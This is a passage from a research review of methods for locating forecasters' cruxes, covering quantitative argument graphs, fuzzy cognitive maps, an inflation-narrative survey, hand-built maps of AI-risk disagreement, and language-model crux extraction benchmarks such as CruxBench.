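Removing a claim is different from learning that it is false. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, assume that a forecaster who rejects a claim believes its opposite, so rejecting a supporter turns it into an attacker. In the illustration, replacing the supporter with an attacker of 0.8 would lower the conclusion to 0.06, while removing the supporter would lower it only to 0.3. Reversing a claim is usually the more relevant test for finding cruxes, but removal is more suitable when the claim's falsehood would prove nothing. For example, if DeepMind had never said it was close to solving the problem, that would hardly be evidence that AI can't solve it.

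Neither test handles redundancy well when run on one claim at a time. If the conclusion gains a second supporter with a strength of 0.8, its own strength rises to 0.78. Removing either supporter lowers it only to 0.7, but removing both lowers it to 0.3. This is the case of the person who has more supporting beliefs than they need. Removing claims in groups solves this problem, and *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) studies measures of how much a set of arguments contributes.

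The ranking also depends on the rule. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes both DF-QuAD and QEM, which adds up the supporters' strengths, subtracts the attackers' strengths and dampens small totals. With the same three numbers, QEM gives a strength of 0.57. Removing the supporter changes it by 0.14 and removing the attacker changes it by 0.13, so the supporter no longer matters much more than the attacker. A claim that ranks high under both rules is a safer candidate.

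To find what divides two people, researchers can use the same graph for both, with each person's own strengths, and swap one strength at a time, much as they can swap probabilities between forecasters. Suppose a second forecaster rates the supporter at 0.2 and the attacker at 0.6, which gives the conclusion a strength of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the first forecaster. If the first forecaster accepted the second's rating of the supporter, the conclusion would fall to 0.4, whereas accepting the second's rating of the attacker would lower it only to 0.6. Their disagreement about the supporter therefore accounts for three-quarters of the gap.

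The difficulty is getting the strengths, which language models can supply, but not very reliably. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) asked 12 open-weight models which of two arguments was better, and the best model agreed with people only moderately (kappa = 0.49). Even a model that agreed perfectly with people would be rating how good an argument is, while a crux map requires a measure of how much its author believes it. Forecasters can provide that by voting on each claim.

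### Argument graphs in forecasting

No published study appears to have applied argument mining to forecast rationales about AI. The closest material is FORECAST2023, a dataset of rationales annotated with support and attack links. The rationales come from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a geopolitical tournament. *Argumentative Strategies and Forecasting Success* (Górska, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) examines how the way forecasters argue relates to how well they forecast.

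Other researchers use argument graphs to improve forecasts rather than to explain disagreements. In Irwin and colleagues' method, someone proposes a forecast, such as a 75% chance that the Tokyo Olympics will not take place in 2020. Others argue that the number is too high or too low, and add arguments that support or attack those claims. Each forecaster votes on the supporting and attacking arguments, and DF-QuAD helps turn that forecaster's votes into a confidence score between −1 and 1. If the score is −0.5, the software lets the forecaster lower the 75% by up to half, but blocks larger cuts and any increase.

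To test this, they reconstructed four past debates from Good Judgment Open, with 242 users and 698 forecasts. The original users had never voted on arguments, so software inferred about 4,700 votes from their comments. Users who hadn't mentioned an argument counted as neutral on it. The rules blocked 82% of the forecasts, and the simulation replaced each of these with the nearest permitted number. Accuracy improved in three debates and got worse in one. Irwin and colleagues put the average reduction in Brier score at 33%, but the scores they list for the four debates average 0.217 without the method and 0.214 with it, a reduction of about 1%. The rules probably blocked so many forecasts more because the inferred votes captured so little of what users thought than because the users were irrational.

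They also tested the method on live users in *Argumentative Forecasting* (2022). The group using their platform had a Brier score 21% lower than a group using a chatroom, and contributed more arguments and forecasts. They call the study small but don't give the number of participants, so it's hard to judge how reliable the result is.

In the coherence study by Gorur and colleagues, 169 visitors to a London science festival in 2024 debated and forecast three events, including whether Nvidia would become the world's most profitable company. The researchers then discarded forecasts that pointed the opposite way from the forecaster's own votes. On Nvidia, this raised the average forecast from 60% to 77%, closer to the benchmark of 80% from the forecasting site Metaculus, but left only six of 38 people. The test is also partly circular because the filter used the same benchmark as its threshold,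 and a forecast close to the benchmark isn't necessarily accurate.

The same study applied the filter to language models, which wrote one argument for and one against each of 2,923 claims from Good Judgment Open:

| Model | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy on coherent forecasts | Forecasts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 77% | 80% | 1,621 |
| Mixtral | 75% | 78% | 1,693 |
| Llama 3 | 75% | 82% | 1,294 |
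| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 80% | 1,716 |

The gains look useful, but the claims come from only 595 questions, many of them multiple-choice. If each question has one correct answer, about 80% of the claims are false, and a program that always answered "no" would match or beat every model on the full set. The filter may produce the gains simply by keeping more of the false claims that are easy to reject.

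Later, Gorur and colleagues merged graphs from several language models and tested them on the same claims and on 388 questions from Metaculus. They used fairly old models whose training ended before the events in those questions. News summaries often improved accuracy on Metaculus, in one case from 68% to 81%. Merging graphs had mixed results. With news summaries and a second layer of arguments, one pair of models scored 75% and 49% separately but 37% once merged. The researchers suspect that irrelevant arguments in the second layer often caused such losses.

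One of their systems came closer to real argument mining. It used existing news summaries as the arguments and only classified each one as supporting or attacking the claim. It was at most 49% accurate on the Good Judgment Open claims. Gorur and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the summaries' lack of argumentative structure, a problem that short forecast rationales share.

### Where the graphs go wrong

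Many of the premises that forecasters disagree about never appear in their rationales. "DeepMind says it is close" supports a high forecast only if the company's remarks are reliable, which some of LEAP's low forecasters doubted. A graph of the high forecasters' rationales would include the remark but omit the disputed premise. A language model can propose missing premises, and the best check is to ask the rationale's author whether they accept the proposed premises. If the author isn't available, the graph should at least mark those premises as inferred.

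Hedges and conditions are also hard to represent in a graph. Claim F counts against a high forecast only if confirmation takes years, but an ordinary attack link can't record that condition. Researchers can make the condition a separate question, then ask forecasters for its probability and for a forecast conditional on it. The method of Irwin and colleagues handles hedged claims better because people using it argue about whether a number is too high or too low. "Progress might slow down" is a good argument that 75% is too high, even though it is a poor argument that AI will fail.

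The strengths are not probabilities, and treating them as such goes badly wrong for rare events. If a sceptic uses a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe as the base score, DF-QuAD raises it to 40% with the supporter of 0.8 and attacker of 0.4. The forecasting method of Irwin and colleagues can instead allow too little change, because its limits are relative to the proposed number. Forecasters debating a proposal of 0.1% could not go above 0.2% in a single round, yet the self-replication finding would have raised the forecast of FRI's median sceptic tenfold. *Forecasting with jury-based probabilistic argumentation*, by Toni, Rago and Cyras, takes a more principled approach, combining forecasters' own subjective probabilities with their arguments. A simpler solution is to use strengths only to decide which claims to ask about, and let forecasters supply the probabilities.

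DF-QuAD also treats every supporter as separate evidence. If two supporters with strength 0.8 both rest on the remark from DeepMind, the conclusion gets 0.78 when it should get 0.7. Removing either supporter changes little, so the remark looks unimportant even though the whole case depends on it. Merging paraphrases doesn't help if the two claims are different, such as "the leading labs expect a solution soon" and "investors are betting on a solution". To see how much the remark matters, researchers need to add it as a separate claim, connect it to both supporters, and test the effect of removing it. The merging program of Gorur and colleagues can't represent this directly, because it builds trees in which each claim supports or attacks only one other.

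Even an accurate graph records what people argued, which may differ from what they weighed. Having every forecaster vote on every claim helps, but the rule that combines the votes may not resemble anyone's reasoning. Gorur and colleagues showed people a fictional forecaster's votes and forecast, and asked whether they agreed with the forecast. Of 100 recruits, 46 passed the attention checks. Their 184 answers matched the coherence rule 52% of the time, a kappa of only 0.15. They accepted 76 forecasts that were incoherent under the rule and rejected 12 that were coherent. The researchers conclude that forecasters need a filter to keep them coherent, but it is at least as likely that people weigh arguments differently from DF-QuAD. If so, the claims DF-QuAD ranks highest may not be the ones that would change their minds. The best remedy is to ask the forecasters what they would forecast if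 each of the few claims with the largest effects turned out to be true or false.

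## Cognitive maps: turning rationales into cause-and-effect diagrams

A cognitive map is a diagram of what a person thinks causes what. Cognitive maps suit rationales about AI because many of these rationales describe chains of cause and effect. For example, a forecaster might argue that more computing power makes AI more capable, that capable AI takes over AI research, and that progress then speeds up. A codebook can record that the forecaster mentioned each step, but not how the forecaster connected them.

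Researchers in fields from management to ecology have drawn such maps since the 1970s, according to Causal Map's *fifty years* (2025), which singles out the contribution of the political scientist Robert Axelrod in *Structure of Decision* (1976). Axelrod's method needs only a text and a careful reader:

1. Find each causal assertion and record the cause, the effect and a sign. The sign is positive if more of the cause brings more of the effect, and negative if it brings less.
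2. Give concepts that mean the same thing the same name, and join the assertions into one diagram.
3. Trace every path from a cause to the outcome. A path with an even number of negative links has a positive effect, and a path with an odd number has a negative one.
4. If all the paths have the same sign, that is the overall effect. If they conflict, the overall effect is indeterminate.

Suppose a forecaster writes that capable AI will speed up research, bringing rapid progress, but will also alarm the public, leading to regulation that slows progress. The path through research is positive and the path through regulation is negative, so the signs don't show which effect is larger. A forecaster at 10% and another at 70% could both have written this rationale.

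### Adding weights

Fuzzy cognitive maps replace each sign with a weight between −1 and 1. Bart Kosko, who introduced them, based the first published one on a 1982 newspaper article about the Middle East by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. The effect along a path is the product of its weights. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Link | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
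|---|---|---|
| Compute growth → AI capability | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI capability → automated AI research | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Automated AI research → rapid progress | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Effect along the whole path | 0.504 | 0.056 |

Both forecasters mention the same four concepts and assert the same three links with the same signs, so counting mentions would show complete agreement, as would Axelrod's signed map. But they give the last link different weights, which makes one path effect nine times the other. If the second forecaster accepted 0.9 for that link, the two effects would be equal.

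Multiplying along paths is enough for a simple chain. For anything more complicated, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, give the standard rule for running a fuzzy map forward. Each concept has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and at each step:

new value of a concept = Φ(sum of [current value of each cause × weight of its link to the concept])

Φ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In matrix terms, the rule multiplies a row of current values by the matrix of weights, then applies Φ to each entry of the result. Suppose Φ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. If compute growth stays at 1 and everything else starts at 0, capability becomes 0.8 after one step, automated research becomes 0.56 after two, and rapid progress becomes 0.504 or 0.056 after three.

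These values depend on the choice of Φ and are not probabilities. With the logistic curve, another common choice, the same two maps give about 0.64 and 0.52 for rapid progress. The forecasters stay in the same order, but their disagreement now looks minor.

The starting values matter too. Someone who shares the first forecaster's map but sets compute growth at 0.2 gets 0.101 for rapid progress instead of 0.504. The two agree about what causes what but disagree about whether the first cause will be present. A crux can be a starting value or a link, just as two forecasters can disagree about P(C) or about their forecasts conditional on C, so a map that records only links will miss some cruxes.

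Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, stress that fuzzy maps can include feedback. In the illustration, rapid progress might make AI more capable. If that link is added with a weight of 0.2, the first forecaster's value for rapid progress settles at 0.577 instead of 0.504, while the second's settles at 0.057 instead of 0.056. The loop widens the gap because it passes through the disputed link.

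### Measuring the distance between two maps

With many forecasters, researchers need a number for how much two maps differ. A simple one is the Jaccard distance, which Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, use to compare people's explanations of inflation:

distance = 1 − (links in both maps ÷ links in either map)

Suppose one person thinks the pandemic disrupted supply chains, which raised prices, and another thinks expensive energy disrupted supply chains, which raised prices. Together they name three different links and share one, so the distance between their lists is 0.67. The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that share no links.

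The Jaccard distance between the two AI forecasters' maps is 0, because it ignores weights. The average difference between their weights is 0.27, which does reflect the dispute. But a weighted distance doesn't show whether a difference affects the forecast. Suppose the forecasters also gave weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to the link from compute growth to higher electricity prices. The total difference in their weights would double, but their forecasts of rapid progress wouldn't change, because no path leads from electricity prices to rapid progress. Distances are good for sorting people into groups, but to find cruxes, researchers can swap one weight at a time between the forecasters, as with the strengths in an argument graph.

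Some of the distance between two maps also comes from the coders. *From Variance to Invariance*, a 2026 study of how people annotate stories about inflation, includes an example of four annotators mapping the same article. All four wrote that energy and food prices raise inflation. Two added that monetary policy lowers it, one added that government spending raises it, and one added nothing. The distances between their maps range from 0 to 0.5. To interpret a distance of 0.5 between two forecasters' maps, researchers therefore need to know how far apart two coders' maps of the same rationale would be.

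### Narratives about inflation

Andre and colleagues' study is the closest large precedent for mapping forecast rationales. Between November 2021 and June 2022, as US inflation climbed to 9.1%, they surveyed more than 10,000 US households and 111 academic economists. Respondents explained in their own words why inflation had risen, then gave probabilities for different rates of future inflation.

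The researchers drew up a list of factors, such as loose monetary policy, labour shortages and price gouging. Research assistants trained in economics, who didn't know the study's purpose, then coded each answer as a graph of causes leading to inflation. In the main surveys, two assistants coded each answer independently, and any conflicts were settled in a third review. The assistants found a causal explanation in 91% of household answers and in every economist's answer. Economists' explanations were longer, averaging 3.6 links compared with 2.8 for households.

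When one coder recorded a factor, the other also recorded it 88% of the time; for links, the figure was 77%. These figures are stronger evidence of agreement than the same percentages would be on the ordinary measure, which also counts the many links that neither coder recorded. Even so, if coders' errors on different links are independent, a second coder would reproduce a chain of three links only about 46% of the time.

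People aren't perfectly consistent either. When 384 respondents in a separate survey explained inflation again three days later, the correlation between the factors they mentioned each time was 0.63. Andre and colleagues reasonably regard this as a sign of stable views in turbulent times, but it also means that a link missing from someone's map may not have come to mind that day. Short forecast rationales probably have the same problem.

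Households' forecasts varied with their explanations. Those that blamed government mismanagement expected inflation over the next year to be 1.2 percentage points higher than similar households that didn't. Those that blamed the energy crisis expected it to be 0.7 points higher. Pent-up demand after the lockdowns ought to fade, and households that pointed to it expected inflation five years ahead to be 0.6 points lower.

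Together, the factors and links predicted about 10% of the variation in one-year forecasts among people whose data was not used to fit the model. Adding measures of the answers' wording, sentiment, length and complexity raised this only to 11%, so the graphs kept most of the predictive information captured by these simple measures of the text. The graphs predicted five-year forecasts less well. AI forecasters explain the future event they are forecasting, not a past one, so their maps might predict their forecasts better, but no comparable study has shown this.

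### Testing whether the map affects the forecast

Someone who dislikes the government might both blame it for inflation and be pessimistic about future inflation, without the blame causing the pessimism. Andre and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they gave randomly chosen households different explanations for inflation.

In April 2022, one group read experts' explanations about pent-up demand, another read about the energy crisis, and a control group read neither. The text about pent-up demand lowered expected inflation by 0.71 points, and the effect was still 0.63 points a day later. About 41% of the people who read it gave that explanation themselves, compared with 3% of the control group.

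The text about the energy crisis made people 29 percentage points more likely to mention energy, but changed their inflation forecasts by only 0.02 points. Andre and colleagues suggest that people already had energy prices in mind, or that energy replaced other explanations that seemed equally long-lasting. This matters for mining rationales because a large change in the reasons people write down can leave their forecasts almost unchanged.

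In a second experiment, in June 2022, households that read about loose monetary policy expected inflation to be 0.40 points lower than households that read about energy did. The central bank had already started raising interest rates, so blaming low rates implied that the problem was being solved.

The third experiment is the most relevant to cruxes. The researchers gave 997 people an explanation based on either government spending or energy. They then showed each person one of two real forecasts, that government spending would rise by 6% or fall by 4%. Among people who had read about spending, those shown the higher forecast expected 1.79 points more inflation than those shown the lower one. Among people who had read about energy, the difference was 0.34 points and not statistically significant. Both groups changed their expectations about spending, so they had taken in the forecasts, but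 they changed their inflation expectations only when they had a reason to connect the two.

Government spending was therefore a crux for one group but barely for the other. Likewise, news that AI had automated AI research should make the first AI forecaster think rapid progress much more likely but barely change the second's forecast. Researchers could check this by asking both for conditional forecasts. The experiments also gave people an explanation and measured its effect, which provides stronger evidence than a correlation between texts and numbers. But the participants were members of the public, and specialists with settled views about AI would probably be harder to influence.

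### Hand-built maps of AI disagreement

The best-known maps of disagreement about AI don't come from forecasters' rationales. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram linking controversial hypotheses to the scenarios and research approaches they favour or disfavour. One hypothesis is that the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Another is that AI capabilities will jump suddenly instead of growing steadily.

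Cottier and Shah worked from published essays, posts and books, and several researchers commented on drafts. They included a hypothesis if it was closely connected to AI systems working against people and they had seen it explained well enough to find it plausible. They left out premises that AI safety researchers mostly accept, which is sensible for a map of disagreement within that community, but a map for sceptical superforecasters would have to include many of them.

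The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", so the diagram is part cognitive map and part argument graph. It has no probabilities or weights, so readers can find the hypotheses they dispute but can't calculate which dispute matters most.

Comments on the diagram show how much it depended on the mapmakers' choices. A reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-pursuing AI to people being economically outcompeted. Replying a few months after the diagram was made, one of the mapmakers offered a likely reason but was unsure of the original one. The mapmaker also said that a different arrow the reader had suggested wasn't a strong enough connection to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Another commenter pointed out that the diagram omitted misuse of AI and whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Whether researchers will be careful could easily be a crux for someone who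 thinks the risk is low.

The MTAIR project extended the diagram. Its 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describes a model based on an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. The model is built in software that can take probability estimates. An arrow from one question to another means that information about the first affects the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second.

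The team wanted experts' probabilities but first had to find out whether the experts understood the questions the same way. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from the project, describes one method, in which participants sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. This reveals differences in how they understand the subject. At the time of the post, the team had tried the method only among themselves and had found no clear way to summarise the results apart from long discussion.

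Members of the project later built an interactive model of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It breaks the argument into six steps and this time includes probabilities, which Carlsmith's reviewers had estimated for each step. The median reviewer's estimates implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. The model gave no result for a few reviewers, because they had been reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the argument. Putting everyone's numbers into one map generally has this weakness, because the map can only compare people who accept its steps.

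### Extracting maps with language models

Building these maps took a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Panda and colleagues also used Kissinger's writing, choosing a newspaper essay on AI that he co-wrote. They guided a language model through three steps. It listed the nouns and noun phrases, kept those that can increase or decrease and have causal links to others, then checked every pair for a causal connection. It supported each link with a quotation and set the link's weight according to the verb. According to Panda and colleagues, models without such guidance often mix up positive and negative links and may add links that aren't in the text.

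The guided maps still depended heavily on which model produced them. Given the same essay and instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 concepts and GPT-4.1 found 20. The two lists contained 24 distinct concepts and shared only 11, a Jaccard distance of 0.54. Newer models may agree more often, but anyone comparing forecasters this way should measure that agreement first.

As a check, Panda and colleagues compared an automatic map of a shorter text with one made by a person. The maps had different numbers of concepts and links, but both settled into the same repeating cycle of values. This is a lenient test for finding cruxes, which requires the individual links to be right. Four concepts that are each on or off have only 16 possible states, and quite different links can lead to the same cycle.

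*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) uses a more suitable method. It compares each extracted link with a reference graph, grades it as a strong match, a weak match or no match, and records whether each concept is broader or narrower than the one in the reference graph. Researchers can then tell, for example, whether links scored low because the model wrote "better AI" where the reference has "automated AI research", or because it made up a cause.

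In *LLM for the development of FCM*, Kafantaris (2026) used a language model to build a fuzzy map from hotel reviews, then checked whether the satisfaction the map predicted matched the reviewers' star ratings, which were not part of the text. A similar test for rationales would hide the forecasts, build the maps, and check whether they predict the hidden numbers. The map of Greek reviews links every hotel feature directly to satisfaction, so it is effectively a weighted list. A map of this form would lose the causal chain that separated the two AI forecasters.

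*Causal Micro-Narratives* (2024) simplifies the task further by sorting sentences into an economist's list of eight causes and 11 effects of inflation. A similar list for rapid AI progress would be easier to apply than a full map, but it would cover only links to or from rapid progress itself, so it would miss a dispute about whether capable AI can automate research.

The system most directly concerned with AI risk is AMTAIR, from Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. It uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, which are causal diagrams with a conditional probability for every combination of causes. It extracts the structure before the probabilities, so a person can correct the structure in between.

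Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's argument and compared the result with maps that two people had made by hand. Meyer reports high agreement on the main links and more variation in the probabilities, but leaves systematic testing to future work. Meyer suggests the system could be useful if it got perhaps 70–80% of the structure right, though this is a target, not a measured result. The target happens to be close to the rate at which Andre and colleagues' trained coders agreed on links.

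A published extract from AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument shows why the probabilities need checking. It gives existential catastrophe a probability of 5%. It also gives a 20.8% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity, a 95% chance of catastrophe if that happens, and no chance otherwise. Those three figures imply a probability of 19.8%, about four times the stated one. Simple arithmetic can catch this kind of error, but a reader who missed it and used the network to find Carlsmith's cruxes would be studying beliefs that contradict each other.

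### Where maps mislead

Converting words into numbers can introduce errors. In a textbook example about wet grass, Meyer's system converted "we usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains to a probability of about 1%. Most people would probably say 10% or 20%. Meyer notes that readers could interpret "likely" as anything from 0.7 to 0.8, and over a chain of three links that range produces effects between 0.34 and 0.51. When the text gives no number, the system instructs the model to estimate one, and the estimate may not reflect the author's beliefs. Here too, the numbers should come from the forecasters wherever possible.

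Coders also supply some of the links. Strict causal mapping includes only explicit links, but Andre and colleagues' coders also recorded ones that respondents had implied. A strict coder leaves a gap wherever the author thought a link too obvious to spell out, while a generous coder may connect ideas that the author never connected. In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer gives the example of a sentence arguing that economic incentives might defeat technical solutions to alignment. AMTAIR might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives, but miss the connection between them, which was the author's point. Averaging maps makes such omissions worse. Panda and colleagues fill in missing concepts with zeros when they combine maps, so a link that one of two forecasters forgot to mention loses half its weight.

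Feedback loops are also a problem, because neither Bayesian networks nor the graphs that Andre and colleagues used allow them. This mattered little in their study, since almost no household described a loop. It would matter more for AI, because many high forecasts centre on the idea that AI improves AI research, which in turn improves AI. Researchers can keep the graph acyclic by giving each concept a date, so that capability in 2027 affects research in 2028, which affects capability in 2029.

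Fuzzy maps allow loops but can produce behaviour that no one predicted. Panda and colleagues' map of the Kissinger essay settles into a four-step cycle, which they interpret as the essay's implicit prediction that generative AI will grow in waves. The cycle may equally be a product of the update rule, whose steps don't represent a fixed length of time. Before attributing such a forecast to an author, researchers should ask whether the author agrees with it.

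The choice of which concepts to merge may matter most. It depends partly on vocabulary, and software has long helped with it. *Cognitive Mapping Meets Semantic Networks* describes WorldView, a program that can combine similar concepts. Andre and colleagues' coders sensibly gave "printing money" and "accommodative monetary policy" the same code. Coarser categories also make coders more consistent, and these coders agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer mentioned any demand-side factor.

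But merging concepts can erase a crux. Suppose a coder decides that "automated AI research" and "rapid progress" both mean that AI is speeding up AI development, and combines them. Both forecasters' maps now have the same two links, weighted 0.8 and 0.7, and the same path effect of 0.56. The maps no longer show the forecasters' ninefold disagreement, which was about whether automated AI research leads to rapid progress. Before combining two concepts, coders should therefore check whether any forecaster thinks one could happen without the other.

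## Using language models to find where rationales part

Argument graphs and cognitive maps start by describing each rationale separately, so mistakes in the descriptions carry over into the comparison. A more direct method is to give a language model two rationales on the same question and ask it to list the factual premises on which they contradict each other.

Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 55% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. She argues that Olympiad medals show AI can find new mathematical ideas, that DeepMind says it is close, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute will confirm a proof quickly. Another forecaster gives 10%, arguing that AI only recombines known ideas and that the institute takes years to confirm a proof. The model should return two cruxes: whether AI can find new mathematical ideas, and whether the institute will confirm a proof in time.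 It should leave out DeepMind's remark because the second forecaster doesn't mention it.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, developed this method for rollouts, which are complete runs of a language model on a question, each with its own reasoning and forecast. In one version, the model splits the texts of two rollouts into single claims and labels each pair of claims as matching, contradictory or unmatched. It then turns the contradictions into yes/no questions and records each text's answer. The questions must be about the world, not about what either text says, and must not restate the question being forecast. The researchers compare every pair of rollouts, even those with the same forecast, because two forecasters can agree on a number for different reasons.

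They tested whether this comparison is necessary, since asking a model in advance what the cruxes will be, or extracting them from a single rollout, would take less compute. They tried all three approaches on 59 games in March Madness, the US college basketball tournament, and on 15 Metaculus events, including several elections and a possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines. For each game, a small OpenAI model wrote nine forecasts, each using a different combination of scouting reports on the two teams. For each Metaculus event, another small model wrote 29 or 30 forecasts, searching the web separately for each one.

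### When are two cruxes the same?

The same crux turns up in many pairs of rollouts under different wordings, so the next step is to group the paraphrases. Checking every pair of cruxes soon takes a lot of computing. Nine rollouts make 36 pairs, which yield about 160 cruxes and so about 13,000 pairs of cruxes to check. A Metaculus event yields about a million such pairs. Reber and colleagues therefore used a reranker, a model that only scores how well one text matches another under a written instruction. They estimate that a language model judging each pair in words would need 86 times as much computing.

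They gave the reranker three definitions of "same crux", which they illustrate with a disagreement about oil:

- *Same question*: both cruxes ask about the same point, however they are worded. "Will world demand still be growing in ten years?" and "Will world demand have peaked by then?" match.
- *Same resolution*: settling one crux would necessarily settle the other. Whether most new cars will be electric doesn't match the questions about demand, because we could learn the answer and still not know what demand will do.
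- *Same dispute*: settling either crux would end the same argument. If two forecasters disagree about demand only because they disagree about electric cars, the question about cars now matches too.

The researchers used the second definition for their main results, and it is probably also the best one for a crux map. The third would merge electric cars with oil demand, which would hide a disagreement about whether one affects the other. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares supporting arguments in opinion essays, uses a scale that distinguishes arguments that share an idea but differ in detail from arguments that share only a broad concern.

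After the reranker scores the pairs, software merges the most similar cruxes step by step and keeps the grouping that stays the same across the widest range of similarity thresholds. For each game or event, the researchers pooled 25 cruxes predicted in advance with 25 found by comparison. The basketball cruxes formed 20.5 clusters on average, and the Metaculus cruxes formed 5.2. The average Metaculus cluster held almost ten cruxes, so these clusters are probably closer to broad subjects than to paraphrases of one question.

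### The permutation baseline

The overlap between the two sets is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both. This number means little by itself, because a crux that matches no other forms its own cluster, which can't contain both kinds. Reber and colleagues therefore keep the clusters fixed, randomly shuffle the labels "predicted" and "found by comparison", and calculate the overlap expected by chance.

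With 25 cruxes of each kind, a cluster of two has a 51% chance of containing both kinds after a shuffle, and a cluster of four has an 89% chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the 50 cruxes form ten clusters of one, ten of two and five of four. The baseline is (10 × 0 + 10 × 0.51 + 5 × 0.89) ÷ 25, or about 38%. If three of the 25 clusters contained both kinds before the shuffle, the overlap would be 12%, much lower than the 38% expected if the two kinds were interchangeable.

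The actual results were similar to this illustration:

| Definition of "same crux" | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: baseline | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | 5.6% | 33.4% | 21.9% | 58.0% |
| Same resolution | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Same dispute | 12.8% | 41.2% | 39.7% | 68.9% |

Under the main definition, 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events fell below their own baselines. The paper says that the models "do worse than a random shuffle". The shuffle reuses the real cruxes, so the baseline is the score we would expect from a set drawn from the same pool, and falling below it doesn't mean doing worse than guessing. Cruxes written for another game would presumably have almost no overlap. The result shows that the predicted cruxes differ systematically from the ones found by comparison, but it doesn't show that the predictions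 were useless.

### Why the predictions missed

Variety among the cruxes found by comparison isn't the main reason the predicted cruxes matched them poorly in basketball. When the researchers split the cruxes found by comparison into random halves, the halves overlapped with each other 3.4 times as much as the predicted cruxes overlapped with the full set.

Vagueness is part of the problem. In basketball, 91% of the cruxes found by comparison include a value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, 97% included a value, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap below the baseline shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because the baseline fell.

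The models also relied on different kinds of evidence. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would decide the game, while one found by comparison was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers against Arizona State on 7 March. The turnover figure is a matter of record that appears in one of the three scouting reports on Iowa State, so rollouts may have differed over it simply because they used different reports. Learning the answer also seems unlikely to change a forecast of who will win by much.

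The study's most important limitation is that nobody tested whether reversing a premise would change the forecast, although the extraction prompt asks for premises that bear on the conclusion. All nine rollouts picked the same winner in 30 of the 59 games, so their disagreements didn't affect the pick, though they may have affected the probability. In the other 29 games, the overlap was 16.0% against a baseline of 40.5%, so the predictions were still poor when the rollouts disagreed about the winner. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they count every crux equally and can't tell whether the missed ones mattered. They suggest weighting cruxes by value of information in future work.

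### How much one rollout reveals

A single rollout did better than prediction. In basketball, its cruxes overlapped by 18.8% against a baseline of 25.1%, a gap of 6.3 points, compared with about 27 points for predicted cruxes on the same test. The baseline is lower here because one rollout yields only about 12 cruxes. Those 12 covered 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing the other rollouts, slightly more than the 25.7% covered by 25 predicted cruxes. One rollout is therefore an efficient source of cruxes, but it misses most of them. In Metaculus, a single rollout did not differ significantly from the baseline, but the test could easily have missed a difference because the clusters were so broad and there were only 15 events.

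In basketball, the number of distinct cruxes rose from about four with two rollouts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. Comparing rollouts in pairs may not be essential. When the researchers extracted cruxes from each basketball rollout separately and pooled them, the overlap with the pairwise cruxes was 28.2%, close to the baseline of 30.8%. Pooling needs only one extraction per rollout, but it doesn't record which rollouts disagree with each other.

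### How robust the finding is

Predicted cruxes also fell below the baseline for three other model families and for every combination of models the researchers tried. Models were at most marginally better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Given the same basketball forecasts, one model extracted 160 cruxes per game and another 59, and switching between them changed the gap by 11 points. On the Metaculus questions, predicting the cruxes a second time changed the gap by about ten points. The Metaculus predictions were also at a disadvantage because the model making them saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches.

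The matching is the weakest part of the method. Reber and colleagues checked the reranker against a language model's judgements of 2,000 pairs of basketball cruxes. Under the main definition, the clustering separated 98% of the distinct pairs but grouped only 68% of the matching pairs. Only 34 pairs matched, and just three of those joined a predicted crux to one found by comparison, the kind of match the overlap depends on. No one compared the model's judgements with people's. Nor has anyone tested whether the extracted cruxes help people forecast better, which the researchers say would take a separate human study.

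### Estimating value of information from market prices

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), including FRI's Ezra Karger, took the opposite approach in *CruxBench* and scored cruxes by how much their answers move beliefs. They selected 293 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events and the price of a "yes" bet serves as a probability. For each question, they gave eight models the same set of up to ten news articles and asked each model for one subquestion that would resolve within a window of up to 30 days. Another model then looked up the subquestion's answer and when it became known. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment and the 24 hours after.

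If the price moves from p to p′, the score is:

score = p′ × log(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) × log((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p))

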